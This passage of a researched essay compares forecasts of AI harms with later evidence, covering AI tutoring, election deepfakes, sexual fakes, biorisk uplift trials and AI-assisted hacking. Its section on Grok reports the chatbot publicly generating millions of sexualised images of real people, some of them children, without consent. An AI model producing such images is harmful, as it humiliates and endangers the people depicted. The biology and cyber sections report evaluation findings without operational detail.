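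The same thing can happen in school. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school to practise mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4, a version designed as a tutor, or only their books and notes. The tutor avoided giving away the answer and gave hints that teachers had helped prepare.

| Group | Practice marks compared with books and notes | Exam marks without AI |
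|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 as a tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Many pupils who used the ordinary chatbot asked it for the solutions. They did well in the practice sessions but had not learned to solve the problems themselves.

Other results are more encouraging. Gregory Kestin and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 194 Harvard physics students, published in 2025. They found that students learned more, and in less time, from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class on the same material. These were motivated students at a selective university, and the researchers tested them soon afterwards, so the advantage might not last or apply elsewhere.

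The harm has occurred, at least among pupils with unrestricted access to a chatbot, but for a different reason than the one Sparrow and colleagues described. Their participants remembered less because they expected to find the information again, whereas the Turkish pupils learned less because the chatbot did the work that would have taught them. A school worried about the Google effect might make its pupils memorise more facts, but that would do little for a pupil who asks a chatbot to solve every equation. Bastani's results suggest giving that pupil a tutor that withholds the solution.

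## From manipulated media to AI fakes in elections and sexual images

DeepMind's researchers left images, video and sound out of their 2021 list of risks, so it does not cover two of the most common warnings about AI. One is that deepfakes of politicians will mislead voters and change election results. The other is that people will use the same tools to make sexual images of others without their consent. Both warnings draw on older abuses of media, but only the one about sexual images has come true on the scale people feared.

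### Disinformation in 2016

The usual precedent for AI fakes in elections is the 2016 US presidential race. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans, and other people published invented news stories, including one claiming that the Pope had endorsed Donald Trump. Facebook told Congress that up to 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts. Many commentators concluded that online falsehoods had helped decide the election.

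Researchers later found little sign of this. The figure of 126 million included anyone who might have scrolled past a single post in two years. In 2019 Nir Grinberg and colleagues reported in *Science* that 1% of the American voters they followed on Twitter accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sites. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues compared what nearly 1,500 Americans had seen on Twitter with how their opinions changed during the campaign. They found no meaningful link between seeing posts from the Russian accounts and a change in opinions or votes. The accounts had mostly reached strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

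Both studies cover only Twitter, and neither measures the effect of the real emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and leaked. Still, anyone who used the 2016 election to predict harm from AI was relying on an earlier harm that nobody had established, as with filter bubbles.

### Forecasts and counts for 2024

People were predicting election deepfakes before the tools worked well. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) quoted a security expert who thought it "only a matter of time" before someone used deepfakes to try to manipulate an election. Fortune (2019) reported that many experts feared such attempts in the 2020 US presidential race.

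The warnings grew louder after ChatGPT appeared. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) described a "near-certain rise in misinformation". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk, partly because of AI. Many experts expected that year's presidential race to be the first "AI election", according to Tech Brew's *What happened to the ‘AI election’?* (2024).

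In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters.

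For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, using a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. Their estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. In India, someone cut the word "not" out of a real video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his rival's victory. Researchers call such crude edits "cheap fakes". The News Literacy Project, an American charity, found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI fakes in misinformation about the US election.

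Other counts were also low. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral AI fakes during the 2024 UK general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found no evidence that AI had measurably changed the result of the US election, but warned that there was too little data to be sure. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues that its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year.

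All these figures include only fakes that somebody noticed. Fact-checkers review a small share of what people post, and fakes that spread through private messages are especially easy to miss. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low number. Counts also don't measure the effect of a single well-timed fake. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording spread of the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seeming to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second, though nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

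The best-known American case was a phone call in January 2024 in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. Biden won the primary anyway. The consultant who ordered the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody tried another fake call on a similar scale.

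The warnings may have reduced the harm. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many questions about the US election, and Meta said its image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the vote. PolitiFact cites experts who think safeguards and new laws helped. Calling a forecast self-defeating requires documented changes like these. But if a fake costs only a few hundred dollars to make without AI, a chatbot's refusal would not stop a well-funded campaign or a foreign government. Safeguards can explain only part of the difference between the forecasts and what happened.

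### Supply, demand and distribution

A better explanation had appeared before any of these counts. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued that AI would mostly increase the supply of misinformation, which was already plentiful. They answered three versions of the fear:

- Quantity: people can already find more falsehoods than they want. A small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions consumes most of them, and more supply does not give anyone more time to read.
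- Quality: Photoshop has long made convincing fakes possible. Most people get their news from a few mainstream sources, so they would rarely see the improved fakes.
- Personalisation: AI might help write a message for each voter, but it doesn't make it cheaper to reach those voters, and tailored political messages have had small effects.

They also calculated that, because reliable news is so much more common than misinformation, AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it improved the appeal of reliable news before misinformation gained the advantage.

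Kapoor and Narayanan stressed the difficulty of distributing fakes in an earlier essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in June 2023. The month before, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon had briefly moved the stock market. The picture was poor, and the bars of a fence visibly merged. It spread because a Twitter account with a blue tick posted it while posing as a news organisation, and large accounts repeated it. An old photograph of a real explosion might have worked just as well.

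A simple formula shows why cheaper fakes need not change many votes:

votes changed = voters reached × share who believe the fake × share of believers who change their vote

If a fake reaches a million voters, 20% believe it, and 1% of those believers change their vote, it changes 2,000 votes. If AI reduces the cost of making the fake from $300 to $1, that doesn't necessarily change how many voters it reaches, how many believe it, or how many believers change their vote. The believers are also likely to be people who already disliked the candidate, so few of them would change their vote.

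The argument has weaknesses. Simon and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from rich democracies and accepted that AI might do more damage elsewhere. They also set aside the possibility that chatbots could win people's trust and then mislead them. Later experiments have shown that chatbots can shift political opinions in conversation.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) disputes that cost, quality and distribution are the main limits. The influencers and political consultants in that study often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote a candidate, because secret attacks could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. Social context also strongly affected whether content spread. The conclusion still holds under this different explanation, since AI does not remove the fear of a lawsuit or make an audience care about a message.

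AI can sometimes help with distribution too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles under their names. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), the operatives placed almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The stories were written well enough to get past editors, so AI had overcome a real obstacle. But the outlets were modest, and publishing a story does not necessarily change votes.

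### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns hardly used AI advertising in 2024, so the November 2026 midterms were a much better test. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?*, 2026). The final figure was $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from groups linked to the Republican Party (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

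Some of the ads were plainly meant to mislead. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In another, James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, seemed to call radicalised white men the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) explains that Talarico never filmed the ad, which came from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

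Yet Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not sway voters. Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates and won his race, while Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot. These results are good evidence against the large effects people had predicted, especially as campaigns were now using AI openly and on a large scale. They did not come from a controlled experiment, though, and some Republicans might have lost by more without the ads.

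The spending also supports the argument about distribution, because the $187 million is what campaigns paid to promote the ads, not to make them. Reaching voters was still expensive, even though AI had made it cheap to fake a senator.

The projected harm, that fakes would change election results, is therefore "not seen". This verdict is narrower than the one on the 2021 projection about disinformation, which only required the falsehoods to appear. It also covers only effects large enough to notice, because a shift of a few thousand votes in a close race could go unnoticed.

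### Harm that may be late or hidden

Some experts think the damage is still to come. Before the 2026 midterms, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, accepted that AI had done far less damage in 2024 than people feared but suggested that its harmful effects could arrive in 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the warning a month before the vote. By then, people had made much the same forecast for 2020, 2024 and 2026. Better tools are a reason to ask the question again, but the forecast can never be proved wrong if people move it to the next election each time.

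Javaid's *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026) gives a more specific reason for delay: AI companies gathered data during the campaign that will help them aim future ads at very narrow audiences. Researchers can test this prediction in 2028, though tailoring has so far added little to the effect of political messages, even those from chatbots.

Another worry is that people will stop believing real recordings. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reported that experts feared this as well as voters falling for fakes. There was already an example in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months when the government released a video of his New Year address for 2019. He looked odd, and a rival politician called the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong. Ajder and colleagues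 explain that forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and that the government said Bongo had suffered a stroke.

Politicians can also exploit this doubt by dismissing a real scandal as fake, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. False claims that a story was misinformation won politicians some support when the scandal was reported in writing, but not when there was a video. This harm cannot be judged yet. People may trust video less as fakes improve, and a yearly survey that showed them a mix of real and fake clips could detect the change.

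Fakes may do damage even when they fool nobody. Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties. Someone who sees an obviously artificial picture of a politician embracing an enemy may dislike the politician a little more without believing that the embrace happened. Counting deceived voters would not measure this effect, but neither would many studies of ordinary attack ads, and it is not clear that AI pictures increase dislike more than cartoons do.

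### Sexual images before Grok

The precedent for sexual fakes was much firmer, because the earlier harm was not in doubt. Long before AI could make such fakes, people pasted the faces of celebrities onto pornographic photographs, and others published private pictures of former partners without consent. Researchers who interviewed 75 people affected by this kind of abuse found that it could cut them off from friends and family and leave them feeling that their lives were under threat.

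Deepfakes were first used for pornography. In November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" started a forum for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. Less than two years later, Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as in December 2018, and 96% were pornographic. All the people in the pornographic videos they analysed were women, and 99% worked in entertainment.

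The researchers worked for Deeptrace, which sold deepfake detection tools, and searched only the English-speaking internet. Ajder acknowledged limits in the data, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Pornographic deepfakes on dedicated sites are also easier to count than a political fake that somebody posts once and deletes. Even so, these problems can't account for a share as large as 96%.

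Famous women were the main victims partly because the technology needed many images of the target. One service asked customers for 250 photographs and took two days to make a video. DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, foreshadowed later tools by producing a fake nude in 30 seconds from one photograph of a clothed woman. Its creators withdrew it within days, saying the world was not ready, but other people had already copied the software and kept distributing it.

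### Grok in early 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly through an account on the social network X. In December 2025 xAI gave it the ability to edit images. Anyone could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same conversation. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

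*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes two estimates of how many of Grok's images were sexual, one by *The New York Times* and the other by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
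| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share that were sexualised | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children |

CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so its total includes many images that were not nude. Neither definition depends on whether the person had agreed to the picture, and some users edited photographs of themselves. The estimate for children is less precise than the others because it comes from 101 images in the sample. But even if only a tenth of the images in the *Times* estimate were non-consensual, that would be 180,000 images in little more than a week. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

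X restricted the image tool to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The abuse became much rarer but did not stop. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok made an image in about 50,000 of them, and roughly 3% of those 50,000 produced a sexual fake of a real person without consent. This figure uses a narrower definition than the January estimates, so the fall was probably smaller than it looks. Many users asked for a series of small changes, such as a tighter outfit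 or a different pose, instead of asking Grok to undress someone.

About 81% of the targets appeared to be women or girls, and 22.7% were private individuals. Deeptrace had found almost no private individuals in 2019. The two studies looked at different places, but the change fits how the technology developed. As the number of photographs a tool needed fell from 250 to one, the danger spread from mainly celebrities to anyone with a profile picture.

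The harm occurred as projected. AI let people do what they had already done with editing software, but faster and to many more people.

### Children and schools

Some of those people are children, and so are some of the perpetrators. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of girls at their school into fake nudes, which they shared in messages. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) includes the case among 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed a child. The paper points out that the girls had never used the app. Age checks or parental controls on the girls' own accounts would not have protected them.

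Such cases have become common. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child-protection charity, one in eight young people said they knew someone who had been targeted with fake nudes, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. The Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child sexual abuse material, recorded 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. A few prolific offenders can make many videos, and better detection may explain part of the increase, but an increase this steep is unlikely to come from better detection alone.

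### Laws against sexual fakes

Governments have responded to sexual fakes more forcefully than to election fakes. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States investigated Grok's images in January 2026, and the European Commission began investigating X. The EU then amended its AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

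It is much too early to see the ban's effects, but earlier attempts suggest that it can remove apps from shops and give large companies a strong reason to block requests for sexual fakes, as X did in January. It will do less about software that people already have on their own computers, as the history of DeepNude shows. Fontana and colleagues cite a study that found a new American law had not reduced activity on three forums where people make sexual fakes.

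Platforms can also be slow to remove content when they have little reason to hurry. In another cited study, researchers reported sexual images on X as non-consensual, and X removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers reported images as copyright violations instead, X took them down quickly.

### The obstacle that AI removed

The two projections concern the same AI technology, which made fakes cheaper and more realistic in both cases. They differ in what else has to happen before anyone is harmed.

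| Requirement | Fake meant to change an election | Sexual fake of a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Making it | Already cheap without AI | Used to take skill, time or many photographs |
| Reaching an audience | Many voters must see it | A few classmates or colleagues are enough |
| Being believed | Usually necessary | Unnecessary, since a known fake can still humiliate |
| Changing behaviour | Voters must change their minds | Unnecessary |

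AI removed the main obstacle for someone who wanted a sexual fake of a neighbour, which was making the picture. Fake pictures had never been very hard to make for people trying to change an election. They had more trouble reaching and persuading voters, and AI helped much less with that.

Grok removed a further obstacle by combining steps that used to be separate. Fontana and colleagues describe four of these steps: finding a tool, getting photographs of the target, making the fake in private, and publishing it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often already there, and Grok would make the fake and publish it in response to one public request. A person who might have hesitated before posting a fake no longer had a separate moment to decide.

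### Who said so beforehand

Kapoor and Narayanan published both parts of this explanation in a June 2023 essay, before the results were known, which makes it more credible than one devised afterwards. They doubted that AI would make disinformation radically more effective, because distribution was the hard part, and wrote that non-consensual deepfakes "are harmful even if they don't scale". Simon and colleagues warned the same year that panic about misinformation could overshadow the problem of non-consensual pornography.

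Predicting more sexual fakes was easier than predicting how fakes would affect elections. Ajder's team had measured sexual fakes four years earlier, and anyone could have extended the trend. In October 2019, Ajder complained that "the debate is all about the politics or fraud" while pornographic deepfakes were already hurting many women (Tech Times, 2019). His team was right about sexual fakes, but it had also warned that democracies around the world were at risk, and that projection has so far been wrong.

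The prediction about elections was harder to make because it contradicted what most experts were saying. Kapoor and Narayanan later assessed their own forecast, which is a reason for caution, but the Alan Turing Institute's counts and the midterms are consistent with their assessment.

The 2023 essay also applied this reasoning to scams. It grouped voice-cloning scams with sexual fakes, because a scammer needs to fool only one person, and targeted scam emails with disinformation, because spam filters and browser warnings already stop many of these emails. Impersonation with faked voices and faces has become common, consistent with that reasoning, but the evidence on scam emails is less clear.

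## From web search and hacking tools to AI-assisted attacks

AI made sexual fakes far easier to produce but added little to what a political campaign could already do with a video editor. Researchers have tried to measure the same added harm, or marginal risk, for two more dangerous uses of AI: planning a biological attack and breaking into computers. In simple terms:

marginal risk = expected harm with the new tool − expected harm without it

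expected harm = people who try × share who succeed × average damage per success

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to break into a certain kind of company and 2% succeed, causing 20 break-ins. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, there are 30 break-ins. If AI also leads another 1,000 people to try, there are 60. Most experiments measure only the success rate, so they would miss the larger effect of the additional attempts.

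*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned marginal risk into a procedure for judging AI models that anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat, including who might cause the harm and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what the model adds.
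5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Comparing AI with an earlier tool can make the answer to the fourth step look small or large. People who think search engines already reveal whatever a chatbot could say will expect chatbots to add almost nothing, but those who think public knowledge is harmless mainly because it is scattered and hard to use will expect chatbots to add a lot.

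### Chatbots and search engines in biology

The reassuring view in biology was that chatbots give people no more information than search engines do. Search engines had existed for decades without causing a wave of biological attacks, so chatbots should not cause one either.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) accepts part of this comparison. People who wanted to build weapons once needed printed manuals, then searched the internet, and will probably ask AI next. But the web is full of contradictory information, and a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. A good enough AI model could sort the reliable advice from the rest and answer follow-up questions.

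Two studies tested the comparison in early 2024. One of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which teams played attackers. The exercise had four scenarios and 15 teams of three, all with internet access (Walsh, 2024). In each scenario, two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

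Walsh thought this might overstate the result, because the teams only wrote plans and planning is one part of an attack. The comparison was also small, with one team per chatbot in each scenario, so a single unusually good or bad team could have hidden a real difference.

The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was larger. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Specialists then marked the written answers without knowing who had used AI.

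| Average gain from GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant. The gain in completeness may also be overstated, because language models write at length while people don't always note down everything they find. OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift" and was surprised by how easily participants found dangerous information online, which supports the comparison with search engines.

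But the study could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged, so it could not show that GPT-4 added nothing. Neither RAND nor OpenAI found a significant difference, yet RAND's conclusion sounded reassuring and OpenAI's sounded like a warning. OpenAI suggested that some of the difference between the studies might be explained by its use of a version of GPT-4 without refusals, its larger sample, and its use of individuals instead of teams.

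### Company trials and a new standard of proof

By 2025 the results of such tests had changed. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a version of its Claude model without safeguards. Those who used the Claude 4 models scored much higher, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. The groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no such trial for six other companies, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was then 18 months old.

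Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, including software that blocks a narrow range of dangerous answers. It said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model could help a beginner build a weapon, though it did not say that the model could. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questions the strength of the evidence behind such decisions.

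OpenAI moved in the same direction. In June it said it expected some of its next models to reach the "high" risk level in its safety framework, Fortune (2025) reported. It then assigned that level in biology to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejected the idea that it should "wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards.

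The models had improved, but the companies had also changed what evidence they needed before acting. In early 2024 they looked for evidence that AI added to the risk, and a year later they looked for evidence that it did not. A small, inconclusive trial that is reassuring under the first standard is therefore alarming under the second. The second standard is easier to defend for a harm that could kill very large numbers of people, but it allows a company to give a "high" rating without having found that the danger is real.

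### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Those with AI also beat experts who had worked without it on three of the four tests with expert scores.

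In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models. All participants received safety training but no technical guidance, and they tried tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

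Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, respectively, overestimating both how many novices would finish and how much AI would help them.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks.

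Participants in both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the different results are more likely due to the tasks than to better models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

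Many experts attribute the gap to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a job and find hard to put into words. If they are right, better models might not help novices much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice and that newer models give more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard anyway. SecureBio, which works to prevent such attacks, produced both articles, the first with RAND. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would show which explanation matters more.

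The comparison with search engines therefore stayed accurate longer for laboratory work than for written plans and problems. For written plans and problems, it was roughly right about GPT-4 in early 2024 but wrong by mid-2025, when models could solve specialised problems and respond to a user's difficulties. For laboratory work, it still described the models of mid-2025 fairly well, but it may not describe those of late 2026.

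It is too early to judge whether AI will lead to a biological attack. None has been publicly recorded, but attempts at biological attacks were already so rare that a few years without an AI-assisted one are weak evidence. If none ever happens, AI companies' safeguards may deserve some credit, since the companies introduced them in response to the warnings and before any known harm. But the safeguards are imperfect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

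The trials also focus on novices, who may not be the people most able to misuse AI. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases of risky biological research that Anthropic found among Claude's users, all involving scientists.

### When the baseline is another AI model

In November 2026 the AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, rather than with web search. Novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the trial was small and its result was not statistically significant.

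This is a sensible test of what Beam adds, because people can already use Kimi K3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downloadable model adds minimal risk if it only offers what is already cheap and available elsewhere. It also points out that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

But a moving baseline can hide a large total increase in risk. If each of five models makes success 1.2 times as likely as the one before it, every developer can say that its own model adds little, even though the fifth makes success about 2.5 times as likely as it was at the start. The process by which American regulators cleared some hip implants had the same weakness, because it relied on their resemblance to earlier implants. A fixed comparison with web search would show the total increase, so a careful evaluation needs both comparisons.

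### The alarm over SATAN

Computer security has an older example of a tool that made public knowledge easier to use. On 5 April 1995, the programmers Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released a free program called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It examined computers over the internet, listed their security flaws and explained how to fix them.

*California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) reports that other people had already published all the flaws, but the information was hard to find and put together. Administrators and intruders could both use the program to find weak points in a network. One market analyst compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, thought the internet was about to be "completely wrecked". Farmer lost his job at the computer company Silicon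 Graphics over the plan to release it.

The more careful warnings were about marginal risk. CERT, an American team that handled internet security emergencies, acknowledged in its 1995 advisory *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* that the flaws were not new. But it argued that a widely available, easy-to-use tool would increase the threat to anyone who had not fixed them. Venema and Farmer replied that intruders already had much more capable tools.

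People downloaded tens of thousands of copies of SATAN within two days, but no wave of attacks had followed by the end of the week, according to Time's *The Devil in the Network*. A month later, Parker admitted that his predictions had not come true but suggested they still would. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) compares the alarm over SATAN with the one over recent AI models and points out that the internet was never wrecked. A free-speech group sponsored the essay, but the essay's account of Parker's failed forecast matches the other evidence.

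Farmer's own research suggests that neither the warnings nor SATAN itself had led administrators to fix their computers. In late 1996 he scanned about 1,700 prominent computers belonging to banks, newspapers and other organisations. In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, Farmer (1996) reported that 65% had potential security problems, compared with 33% of a randomly chosen group, and that intruders could have entered almost a third of the prominent ones with hardly any effort. His scans could easily have looked like an attack, but he received only three emails about them (*Testing methodology*).

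So 20 months after the release, the flaws were still there and the tool was still available. Venema and Farmer's point about intruders' existing tools partly explains why the release was harmless. Farmer's survey suggests that there was also little to steal. He wrote that intruders had been "generally benign" and feared that this would change as money moved onto public networks. If he was right, SATAN's release is weak evidence that a similar tool would be harmless in 2026, when criminals can steal billions of dollars online.

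### Fuzzers and the case for defenders

People who expect AI to eventually improve security often prefer a different precedent, the fuzzer. A fuzzer feeds huge amounts of random or slightly altered input to other software and checks for crashes, which may reveal a flaw. Anthropic made the comparison in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

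In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that fuzzers helped attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but later became an essential defence. The OSS-Fuzz project, for example, now runs them on important open-source software. They expect language models to follow the same course, with defenders gaining more in the long run, but warn that attackers could gain more at first.

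There is a good causal reason to expect this. A developer can run the tool before releasing a program and remove flaws that no attacker has ever seen. One repair can protect everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to keep finding new flaws as the old ones are fixed. This reasoning applies whether the tool is a fuzzer or a language model.

The comparison is weaker after someone finds a flaw. A fuzzer's crash report is usually only the start of an attack, and a skilled person used to need days or weeks to turn it into a working break-in. Mythos Preview could often turn the flaw into a working break-in too.

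| | SATAN | Typical fuzzer | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws nobody knew about | No | Yes | Yes |
| Turns a flaw into a working attack | No | No | Often |
| Who could use it at first | Anyone with a suitable computer | Anyone, for the popular free ones | Selected organisations |

This ability appeared suddenly. When Carlini and colleagues tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox web browser, it produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same test. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That gap had been a strong reason to think AI would favour defenders, but it did not hold for the next model.

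Employees with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. SATAN searched for 11 well-known problems, so reassurance based on it no longer applies to tools like Mythos Preview.

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can also repair them quickly. When Anthropic published its results, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that the model had found. Testing had been going on for only about a month, so the figure is weak evidence of how many they would eventually repair, but it shows that a model can find flaws much faster than developers repair them. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting only them use the model. According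 to Anthropic's marketing page *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Mozilla used the model to fix an additional 271 problems in Firefox's April release, more than 20 times its monthly average.

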